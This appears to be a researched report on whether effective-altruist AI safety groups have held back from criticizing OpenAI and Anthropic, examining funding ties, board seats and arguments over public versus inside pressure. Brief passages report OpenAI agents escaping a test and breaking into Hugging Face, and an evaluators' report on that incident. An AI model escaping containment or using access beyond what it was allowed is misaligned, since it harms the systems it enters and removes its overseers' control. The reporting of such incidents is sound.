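# Have effective-altruist AI safety groups been reluctant to criticize OpenAI and Anthropic?

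## Who is said to have stayed quiet, and about what?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It emerged in the early 2010s, mainly around Oxford University and Silicon Valley. Its followers first focused on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Matsakis (2023) recounted in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that in recent years they have put growing weight on humanity's long-term future and on the danger that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe. People in the field call that danger AI risk.

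The dispute centres on two labs, meaning companies that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and for years its directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they wanted a company that put safety first and believed they had to build advanced models themselves to lead on safety.

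People from EA helped fund, advise and staff both labs. The ties to Anthropic remain close. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one EA conference in early 2026. EA donors and staff also built many of the safety groups, the nonprofits that work on risks from advanced AI. Critics say these groups, which one might expect to hold the labs to account, have been reluctant to do so.

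### The safety groups

A few donors fund a large part of the field. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest grantmaking adviser in EA. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays for most of them. Matsakis reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs another important source of funding, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

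Career advisers steer people towards the jobs they think matter most. The best known, 80,000 Hours, recommended working at OpenAI for years. Research groups such as Redwood Research study how to keep AI systems under control. Evaluators test a lab's models for dangerous abilities or behavior, usually with access that the lab grants. Critics name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) more often than any other evaluator.

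Policy and advocacy groups are the most varied. Some are think tanks, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Encode campaigns for AI legislation, and PauseAI wants development to stop. Public First Action spends money on elections. Its only publicly disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million that the group may not use to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

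The phrase "linked to EA" is used here for many kinds of connection. Daniel Colson, who founded the AI Policy Institute, once helped run a project that set up EA student groups and has since tried to distance himself from the movement. A link of that kind is weak evidence of what his institute will publish.

### Two accusations that pull in opposite directions

Some insiders say the groups went easy on companies that endanger everyone. In *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?*, a member of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, listed EA's ties to OpenAI, including a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. The member said OpenAI had arguably done harm by speeding up AI development while neglecting safety, and asked why leading figures, and organizations such as 80,000 Hours, had not said so plainly. Holly Elmore, a PauseAI organizer, was much angrier in *Influence from within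 on AI doesn't work so bye bye*. She told EA's members that many of them had once taken OpenAI for a friend and were now making the same mistake with Anthropic. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), the person who started a lobbying campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI complained of approaches that "avoid alienating friends in a community that is intertwined with AI companies".

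These writers have different complaints. The forum member wanted criticism of a named lab. Elmore objected above all to friendship with the labs and to safety-minded people taking their salaries. The ControlAI essay is mostly about lawmakers, who, according to its author, had seldom heard about extinction risk from the groups that might have told them. Whether a think tank talks about extinction doesn't determine whether it criticizes a lab such as OpenAI by name. This report counts only criticism of a named lab as public criticism, so evidence about the other complaints is only indirectly relevant.

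The ControlAI essay also drew a strong rebuttal. Its author had cited the support of 112 British lawmakers as proof that blunt talk works, and had treated choosing other projects as a form of avoidance. One commenter replied that only 35 of the 112 were members of the 650-seat House of Commons, and that the author could not call people in evaluation or incremental policy work corrupt without first showing that ControlAI's methods work better.

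Outside critics see the same ties as evidence that the groups' money and people serve the leading labs. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed Politico's reporting that the three senators closest to the Senate majority leader on AI legislation each had such a fellow, and that a fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that talk of long-term risk would distract Congress from rules that would restrain the companies sooner.

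In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused one of Anthropic's co-founders of using "fear-mongering" to achieve "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and judged that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their worries.

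A year later, critics were making the charge against the nonprofits too. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that Anthropic's allies backed organizations that warn of AI's harms. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, made a similar case. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that the evaluators also faced criticism. On X, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) claimed that METR could not judge Anthropic fairly because the foundation money behind METR was largely in Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. It also included METR's position that it accepts no funding from any lab, though the labs do give it substantial free use of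 their models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied in the same article that the shares had not gone to his organization.

Insiders think there is too little alarm about the companies, while the critics of 2026, Bass and The Stanford Review, think there is too much and that Anthropic profits from it. They cannot both be right, but they agree that Anthropic gets off lightly. Comparing how the groups treat the two labs could help explain why. If jobs and friendships at both labs keep people quiet, the groups would go easy on both. If Anthropic's money is the reason, they would criticize OpenAI freely and spare Anthropic.

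Much of this writing treats a tie as if it were proof of influence. *Follow the Power* (2026), a partisan and pseudonymous essay, is an example with specific facts. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and in 2025 his fund recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The essay suggests a motive, a shared interest in rules about who may build advanced AI, but concedes that "No document shows Tallinn directing a post." The posts in question helped to spread the resignation thread of Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with human lives. In this instance, people whose groups took Tallinn's money amplified an attack on a company in which he had invested, which counts against the view that such money buys silence.

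### Four explanations of silence

If a group did say less about a lab than the facts called for, the reason matters, because different causes have different remedies and would leave different evidence.

There is some testimony of self-censorship, in which people hold back criticisms they believe for fear of losing a grant, a job offer or a friend. A commenter on Elmore's farewell post blamed the scarcity of open opposition to working at the labs on "social conformity and fear of social risk". A technical researcher, replying to Elmore in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, described policy professionals as "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause, and invited insiders to disagree. The half-joking *Suspicion of Anthropic Silent Shadow (AKA "Sass" or "Sassy")*, which was published anyway, lists six reasons not to write it, including that the people it criticizes were paying the writer and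 that their companies could cut off the writer's software access. All of this testimony comes from people already unhappy with the labs, and one person's report of another's fear is weak evidence.

If funders who like the labs' approach back applicants who like it too, the field can end up with few critics after some years without anyone being afraid to speak. The ControlAI author recalled people asking, during fundraising, why they should not support some less problematic project. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter relayed Elmore's claim that many EA institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause because it could jeopardize their influence. A rejected applicant may have had a weak proposal, so such accounts need checking against what the same funders did support.

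The people who stayed quiet may have seen less to criticize. One commenter on *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?* guessed that many in EA think a single company's conduct matters little when so many others are racing. Another, who doubts the whole case for AI risk, said that some people see Anthropic as the good company and OpenAI as the bad one. People can also sincerely hold mixed views. Albergotti quoted Rob Miles, who makes videos on AI safety, as saying that Anthropic was well positioned to handle the problem, but that it would still be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

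A commenter on Elmore's post cited survey figures that limit how much this explanation can account for. Among EA Forum users, 13% wanted human-level AI never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold arrived. Together, 60% favored a ban or some kind of pause, which is far from what the labs are doing. Only 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab. But forum users may not share the views of safety groups' staff, and a person can want a pause and still think Anthropic is better than its rivals.

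Tactical silence is deliberate. A group withholds a complaint while it pursues inside influence (trying to change a lab through board seats, jobs, advice or private talks) and goes public when that fails. This explanation is easy to give after the fact, so it needs a record of what the group asked for, when, and how the lab responded.

| Explanation | Private views against public ones | When a person leaves the job or loses the tie | When criticism appears |
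|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Harsher in private | Criticism sharpens | When speaking costs less |
| Selection | The same for those inside; the critics are elsewhere | Little changes | Mostly from people without the funding or the jobs |
| Sincere agreement | The same | Little changes unless the facts do | After new evidence, and from friendly people too |
| Tactics | Harsher in private, and the lab has heard it | Criticism sharpens if private pressure had failed | Soon after private pressure fails |

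Several people resigned from OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 and then criticized it harshly. This pattern can fit self-censorship, tactics or an honest change of mind, and the best way to tell which is to look at what the person had said inside the company before resigning. More than one explanation can also be true. A funder might choose grantees who are friendly to the labs, and a few of them might then withhold criticism when a lab disappoints them.

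### How strong a criticism is, and why counting posts is not enough

Public and private criticisms of a lab differ in how far they commit an organization. The mildest is a private objection, which only the lab hears. A staff member's post is public but commits nobody else. A critical finding goes further, because an organization puts its name to facts that embarrass a lab, even if it passes no judgment on them. METR and Redwood Research did this in August 2026 with a 91-page report on a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Next is an official statement, in which an organization says that a named lab has done wrong. The strongest is open opposition in law or politics, as when Encode filed a court brief in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. This order doesn't reflect harm to the lab, since a dry test result may hurt more than an angry statement.

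Members of the EA Forum have often denounced OpenAI. In a reply to *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?*, one called its founding a candidate for the worst event in history. Such posts refute the claim that nobody in EA criticizes the lab, but they don't show whether EA organizations do. Another commenter noted that EA has no organization that usually takes positions on the community's behalf. Even an organization that has never criticized OpenAI may not be singling it out, since it may never have criticized any company.

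Counting public criticisms doesn't show how often groups stayed quiet, because nobody has listed the occasions on which a fair-minded group would have spoken, and the count misses objections made in private. Insiders' impressions are limited too. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace reported a notable lack of interest in slowing AI in her part of the safety community, but added that this was one person's view of a big community. Better evidence can come from comparing how one group responded to similar conduct at each lab, or what one person said before and after leaving a job.

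### Events from 2017 to November 2026

- 2017: Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joins OpenAI's board.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic. Karnofsky, whose wife is one of them, leaves OpenAI's board.
- October 2023: Politico reports on the AI fellows in Washington.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board fires the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns five days later. People with deep ties to EA held three of the six seats, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023).
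- May 2024: Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigns, writes that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joins Anthropic, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported.
- Early 2025: Moskovitz and Tuna move an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Forbes reporting that Protos cited.
- October 2025: Sacks attacks Anthropic. In the same week an OpenAI executive defends the company's subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to Encode and other nonprofits, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.
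- July 2026: OpenAI agents escape a test and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some 1,300 lab employees sign a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that labs give outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees.
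- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading, on the date that Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* gives. The debut values the company at $1.5 trillion and the founders' pledges to charity at $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

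## Did the hope of influencing the labs from inside discourage criticism?

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is the best-documented attempt by an EA organization to influence a lab from inside. The funder's staff wrote down their reasons before anyone knew the outcome, so their account shows what they hoped to gain and how a funder talks about a company it has just joined.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted for its $30 million

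In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it had recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked. In return, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), close analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

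OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant in response. Its staff thought a donation alone would probably do some good, but they wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. They expected the leading companies, with the best researchers, to determine how much safety work got done and how respectable it became. Only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, clearly fitted that description. If AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years or so, they thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any group working only on risk. They wanted the partnership to leave them well placed for situations they could not foresee, though they did not claim to know how they would use the influence it gave them.

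This plan did not require silence, and Open Philanthropy did publish one disagreement with OpenAI. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy wrote that wide distribution might reduce the risks, or might increase them if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. It added that OpenAI's later writing leaned towards the more cautious view, that it no longer knew of any clear disagreements between them, and that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us". It also disclosed that Karnofsky had close family and household ties to OpenAI researchers.

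OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's write-up of its grant to OpenAI before publication. Such a review can catch factual errors, and there is no evidence that they softened anything. But years later, people arguing about the grant on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many members with EA, could not agree on how to read the write-up's mild phrases. One critic read "may turn out to be a promising strategy" as a sign that Open Philanthropy had taken a reckless idea seriously, then conceded that it could be a polite way of playing the idea down. Another participant wondered whether the sentence about a plain donation doing good was sincere or meant to avoid badmouthing a grantee. Once a funder and a lab are partners, outsiders have trouble telling whether the funder's mild language reflects its opinion or politeness.

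Open Philanthropy also planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and how far the two still agreed about the risks. The staff planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, but did not commit to publishing either.

They would decide whether to renew the grant by asking whether OpenAI was a significant positive force against AI risk, "and/or" whether their own involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. The second criterion made the test looser than it looks, because OpenAI's failings could be a reason to stay involved. A director who reasons this way has little cause to criticize OpenAI publicly until he has given up on fixing the problem from inside.

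### What came of the board seat

Outsiders know little about what Karnofsky achieved before he left the board in 2021. Someone close to the deal later reread messages from 2016, talked to Karnofsky, and wrote on the EA Forum that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The writer was unsure what the law allowed anyone to share, and added that it is hard to show what any single director changed. Directors normally have to keep board business confidential, so the seat limited what Karnofsky could publish about any objections he raised in meetings. But nobody has shown that he had a harsh criticism to make.

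The same person thought it practically certain that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. With less money, it would probably have raised funds and set up its for-profit arm sooner than it did in 2019. A commenter disagreed, arguing that this kind of research depends partly on luck. As an illustration, the commenter supposed that each $1 million pays for one attempt with a 1% chance of a breakthrough. A $30 million grant would then give OpenAI a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough if it had no other money, but would raise its chance only from about 87% to 90% if it could already afford 200 attempts. The possible harm therefore depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. However, a critic cited figures that put OpenAI's 2017 spending at roughly $32 million, about three times Open Philanthropy's yearly payment.

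Karnofsky defended the decision in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He granted that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called it highly debatable whether OpenAI was a negative force, and he thought it was more interested in the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He also said that judging the grant was different from judging OpenAI, since much of the point had been to take part in its early decisions. By then he no longer had a board seat to protect, so his continued defense of OpenAI looks more like sincere agreement than tactical silence, although he was also defending his own judgment.

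Critics were harsher after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. One LessWrong user argued that the grant was so clearly a mistake from the start that people should trust everyone involved less. This critic said the grant had brought little influence, while OpenAI had gained a reputation for safety and a supply of recruits. A defender replied that betting markets had shown a good chance that Altman would stay out, and that if he had, the critic would hardly have called the influence small. The critic conceded a little on that point. Others thought the grant was sound and the real failure was the later loss of the board seats.

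A more specific complaint concerned OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, contract terms that forbid criticizing the company. Someone had raised them with Karnofsky in 2022, and he answered that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one. The complainant thought he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI. Karnofsky had left the board by then, so it is debatable whether he had a duty to ask. Still, when people justify access by what it lets them learn, it is fair to ask why they didn't use it.

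Some EA supporters of the grant also valued the people who went to work at OpenAI more than the money. One of them, who thought the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, estimated that staff with EA motives had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by six months to three years. This is a guess, and the same person said others usually gave lower figures. If it is roughly right, the inside strategy did a lot of harm by its supporters' own standards, and it would have been worth saying so publicly and early.

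### The case for staying on good terms

Direct testimony about holding back comes from individuals. In a LessWrong discussion about whether to debate OpenAI in public, one participant admitted that they had once opposed doing so and had acted as if "there was a benevolent conspiracy" that knew which conversations would help. They had since come to believe in it less, and also thought that private discussions leave no record that people in other organizations can use. This first-hand account of tactical restraint is better evidence than the usual reports about what other people are afraid to say, although the participant didn't identify any particular criticism they had withheld.

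Another view in that discussion was that public argument about OpenAI would be useless and risky, and that private conversations would work better. On this view, outsiders didn't understand the company's incentives or plans. OpenAI's staff, many of whom came from the same community, would feel that friends were plotting against them and might cut off contact. The doubters inside might leave, and those who remained would listen even less.

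Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in EA, gave the fullest version of this reasoning. He began *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), also known as *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, by imagining Exxon and Greenpeace as one happy community whose members go to the same parties. He wrote that AI really was like that, partly because people worried about safety had helped start the leading labs. His readers often asked why the movement wasn't more hostile to the labs.

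Alexander's main answer was that a campaign to shame AI companies would slow DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were more susceptible to shame, and give the lead to firms that cared less about safety. He asked readers whether they would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he admitted that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might change the answer.

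He also listed the benefits of the safety field's friendship with the labs. The labs paid for good safety teams and gave them the latest models. AI researchers, whom the safety field needed to recruit, did not yet see the field as an enemy. Companies might help with stopgap rules, and one team was already trying to get them to agree on a common policy for publishing dangerous results. Given these benefits, he found the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim". He was writing about campaigns to shame or slow the labs, which go well beyond criticism, and he criticized the labs himself. He wrote that it was probably only a matter of time before Anthropic built the thing it was supposed to prevent.

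An essay replying to him, also titled *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, explained the friendliness differently. It argued that people who build AI and people who work on making it safe mostly share a belief that humanity should aim for a technological utopia. If so, many of them stayed friendly because they shared a goal, and would have done so even without hoping to influence the labs from inside.

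Katja Grace answered Alexander in December 2022, in her AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI. She began with the race, since his worry about shaming the careful labs depends on it. In one of her simplified games, each of two players chooses whether to build a dangerous AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything they have, worth 10 units. If they survive and only one of them has built, the builder takes the other's 10 units. The average result for one player is:

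| | The other player holds off | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold off | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so two labs that trusted each other to hold off building would both want to hold off. With the same stakes, building is the better choice whatever the rival does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. Grace stressed that such numbers are invented. She argued that people too readily assume they are in a race they have to win, and if they are not, there is less reason to shield the friendliest lab from criticism.

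She also objected to calling such pressure a betrayal, arguing that urging caution on AI researchers is cooperative because most of them don't want to destroy the world and many think the danger is real. She found it odd that "cooperation" had come to mean safety people keeping quiet about what they wanted while the labs went ahead. If people feared that the labs would retaliate, she thought they should say "we might get punished" and drop the moral language. Others did have that fear, including the researcher Steven Byrnes, whom she quoted as expecting a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites".

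Grace's most useful point for judging the safety groups is that "we" includes people with different ties to the labs. Even if an organization with friends at OpenAI could not risk attacking it, plenty of people have no such friends and could. Alexander's argument might justify restraint by some groups, but it can't justify asking everyone to be restrained.

### Speaking plainly

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour wrote that many people in AI safety had told them privately that progress towards human-level AI should stop. These people thought a stop was infeasible, so they argued publicly for something milder in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably leads listeners to false beliefs, and said that people did it for personal gain.

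Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a lab's own published rules on the safeguards its models need as their abilities grow. Anthropic had one, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, promoted the idea. Leahy and Alfour accused people who believed AI development should stop of endorsing these policies much more loudly than they voiced that belief. As a result, the pair wrote, they were often told that their own view was a minority one. They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence".

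Christiano, apparently replying himself, denied ever having hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, usually adding that this would be costly and politically hard. Another commenter, who disclosed friendships with the groups under attack, thought that well-made scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator enforced them. This commenter said that many of the people Leahy and Alfour accused held a broadly similar view and so had nothing to confess. A third pointed out that seeking influence to prevent a catastrophe isn't what most people mean by personal gain. A researcher at Christiano's organization asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection with ControlAI. ControlAI was campaigning against scaling policies, and its director also worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture.

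The most persuasive support came from Eli Tyre, a commenter who disliked the pair's framing. He had talked to a number of people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. He thought many of them said only things they believed but, to keep their credibility with officials, left out beliefs that sounded too extreme, such as the fear that AI itself might take over. His account is good evidence that they kept quiet about extinction for tactical reasons, but much weaker evidence that they kept quiet about OpenAI or Anthropic, because a politician who finds talk of a takeover bizarre may still be willing to hear that a company broke a promise.

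The argument about definitions continued in a follow-up, *on lies and liars*, in which one of the pair complained about readers who had answered that lies of omission are not lies. The definition matters for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't change the effect on public debate.

In a 2023 essay, the PauseAI organizer Holly Elmore focused more on what the AI safety movement was missing than on blame. She argued that it had played only the inside game, working within a system to change it, and not the outside game, pressuring it from outside, because most people had dismissed the danger as science fiction until ChatGPT. She predicted that EA would keep helping the labs and that much of the influence it hoped for in return would never come, since the companies had little need of EA.

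Her best example came from campaigns for farm animals. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, praised the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a clean-meat startup, while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. Both groups belonged to the same movement, and the attacks did not seem to shut the friendlier one out. In Elmore's experience, radicals could even make it easier for moderates to be heard. The comparison has limits, because animal charities don't usually depend on a meat company for technical access, as some evaluators depend on a lab.

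Several readers worried that public pressure could backfire. One asked whether Microsoft executives would still have signed a 2023 open letter about AI risk if protests had begun six months earlier. Another favored courteous public campaigning and pointed to Martin Luther King as someone who condemned injustice clearly without hostility. Elmore agreed to start with friendly methods but would not permanently rule out nonviolent hostility, because she thought the companies' own conduct was already hostile and reckless. A psychologist in the discussion noted that temperament and position are separate, since a person can be abrasive inside a company or polite on a picket line. On that view, a group can publicly say that a lab did wrong while staying courteous and perhaps keeping its access.

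Two years later, in June 2025, Elmore gave a less charitable explanation in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*. She wrote that EA's members did not want to stop the momentum of technology because they saw themselves as a "technocracy elite" and not as grassroots organizers. She also reported that Carl Shulman, a researcher whose doubts about a pause others had cited, had told her his doubts applied only to unilateral pauses. If she relayed that correctly, people had been citing him in support of a broader view than he held. Her claim about EA's self-image is an allegation of motive, and she gave no evidence to distinguish that motive from honest disagreement about pauses.

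Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy, defended quiet work. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, export controls on chips and the labs' own scaling policies.

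Muehlhauser's list only partly supports the case for inside influence, because only the scaling policies belong to the labs. The rest came mainly from governments, and a group can work patiently with officials in Brussels or Washington while still criticizing OpenAI or Anthropic. Muehlhauser also thought that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should make their case "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle was a lack of political will. He attributed his differences with the loudest pessimists to how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood technology, not to what is socially acceptable to say. He had believed since 2010 that superintelligence built in anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He said so openly while working at the largest funder in the field, which is some evidence that a person could hold such a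 job and be blunt about the danger.

### Should one group hold back for the sake of the others?

Even a group with no friends at a lab might hesitate to criticize it if doing so could make other groups lose their access. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a closely related problem. If several people who all want the common good can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on personal judgment, they will take the step more often than they should.

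Suppose ten scientists each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Nine may rightly judge that publication would do harm, but the discovery still gets out if the tenth underestimates that harm, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person in the group. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner is the person who valued the item most highly and so may have paid too much. Bostrom and his colleagues proposed a principle of conformity to discourage people from acting alone. Under it, people might talk first, vote, or defer to what the rest of the group thinks.

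People have used similar reasoning against public pressure on the labs. Elmore wrote that after she began campaigning in April 2023, many people told her that anything done under the banner of AI safety would reflect on everyone in the field. The fear she heard most was that labs would stop cooperating with the whole community if some of its members were uncooperative. The LessWrong warning was that open argument could damage OpenAI's future relations with that site's community. Both warnings rest on the idea that one careless critic could destroy the labs' goodwill toward everyone, though neither used the philosophers' term.

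A made-up example shows when this reasoning works. Ten safety groups are deciding whether to criticize a lab. The true value of criticizing it is +1 if that would do good overall and −1 if it would do harm. Each group estimates this value with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1, and wants to criticize the lab if its estimate is above zero.

If criticism would do harm, each of the ten groups has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to speak. If they decide independently, at least one speaks about 82% of the time. Requiring six of the ten to agree before anyone speaks reduces this to about 0.2%. The rule rarely blocks criticism that would do good, because in that case six or more groups agree about 99% of the time.

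Suppose instead that criticism would do good, but that the groups share funders, friends and hopes of influence, and that these ties lower every group's estimate of its value by 2. Criticism with a value of +1 then looks to each group as if it had a value of −1. The chance that at least one group speaks is still 82%, but speaking is now the right choice, and the six-of-ten rule blocks nearly all useful criticism.

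| Illustration | At least one group speaks | Six of ten agree to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism would do harm, no shared bias | 82%, wrongly | 0.2% |
| Criticism would do good, no shared bias | almost 100%, rightly | 99% |
| Criticism would do good, shared bias of −2 | 82%, rightly | 0.2% |

The bias of −2 is an assumption chosen for illustration. Nobody has measured the real bias, and it could also be positive. If ten protest groups all overestimated the benefit of denouncing a lab by 2, a vote among them would approve a harmful denunciation 99% of the time.

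There are also reasons to doubt that conformity is a good habit in general. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the principle, notes that Bostrom and his colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support it. Criticism is also easier to correct than many of the acts used to illustrate the curse, such as releasing rabbits in Australia. A lab can reply to a false accusation and the accuser can withdraw it, though a working relationship may not recover so easily.

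A group that is unsure whether to speak out can still learn something by asking others first. It should ask people who don't share its funders, friends or hopes for a particular lab, because deferring to others helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

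## Did shared funders discourage criticism?

Groups that judge a lab separately may still consider how the same donor would react. Most of the money for safety groups seems to have come from the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who both invested in Anthropic. For those ties to discourage criticism, a group has to need the money, believe the donor would mind the criticism, and hold back because of it. Grant records can show how much a group needs the money, but showing what it believed and whether it held back takes testimony or a documented case.

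### Who recommends the grants and who pays

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna relied on Open Philanthropy's staff to find and investigate projects for it. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, traces the arrangement to a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy became independent in 2017.

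For years outsiders had little reason to distinguish Good Ventures, the funder, from Open Philanthropy, its adviser. In an EA Forum discussion that began in November 2024, one critic recalled that Good Ventures used to reject almost none of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. The critic thought trust between the two had since partly broken down, so applicants now had to worry about what the couple behind Good Ventures wanted as well as what Open Philanthropy's staff thought. Luke Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, agreed that people should stop saying "Open Phil is funding" a group when Good Ventures was paying.

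The two disagreed about how much other money there was, and nobody produced full accounts. The critic estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, particularly for his own team. He wrote that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures in the past year. The critic then offered to bet on a share above 90% for 2024, excluding grants the other donors would have made anyway, but conceded that the share could be much lower in AI policy.

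When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it moved further towards advising others by offering free advice to other major donors (Associated Press, *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*, 2025).

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding is hard to establish. The only percentages available come from Longterm Wiki, which gives no sources for them. It estimates that Coefficient provides $65 million a year, or about 55% of the total, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million (25%) and Tallinn directly $10 million (8%). The wiki's own total is $120 million to $150 million, which would make Coefficient's share 43% to 54%. Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so on these figures he and Coefficient together supplied between 70% and 88% of the funding.

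Those amounts are now far too low. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff said they expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus additional money from dozens of other funders. Good Ventures' share would be above 90% if no other funder had increased its giving since the wiki's estimate, but others probably have, so the true share is unknown.

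Even the $1 billion figure for AI needs some caution. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* says that roughly half of that total is a one-off allocation to GiveWell's recommended health charities. Adding $1 billion for AI would leave nothing for animal welfare or anything else Coefficient supports, so at least one of the three figures must be imprecise.

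Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it asks other donors to correct its blind spots. The EA Forum essay *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues for splitting the money among several large funders, partly because people who think independently in different organizations are more likely to hedge against each other's errors. It warns that one dominant funder can produce a "party line". This could come from self-censorship or from selection.

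### From a few percent of a budget to nearly all of it

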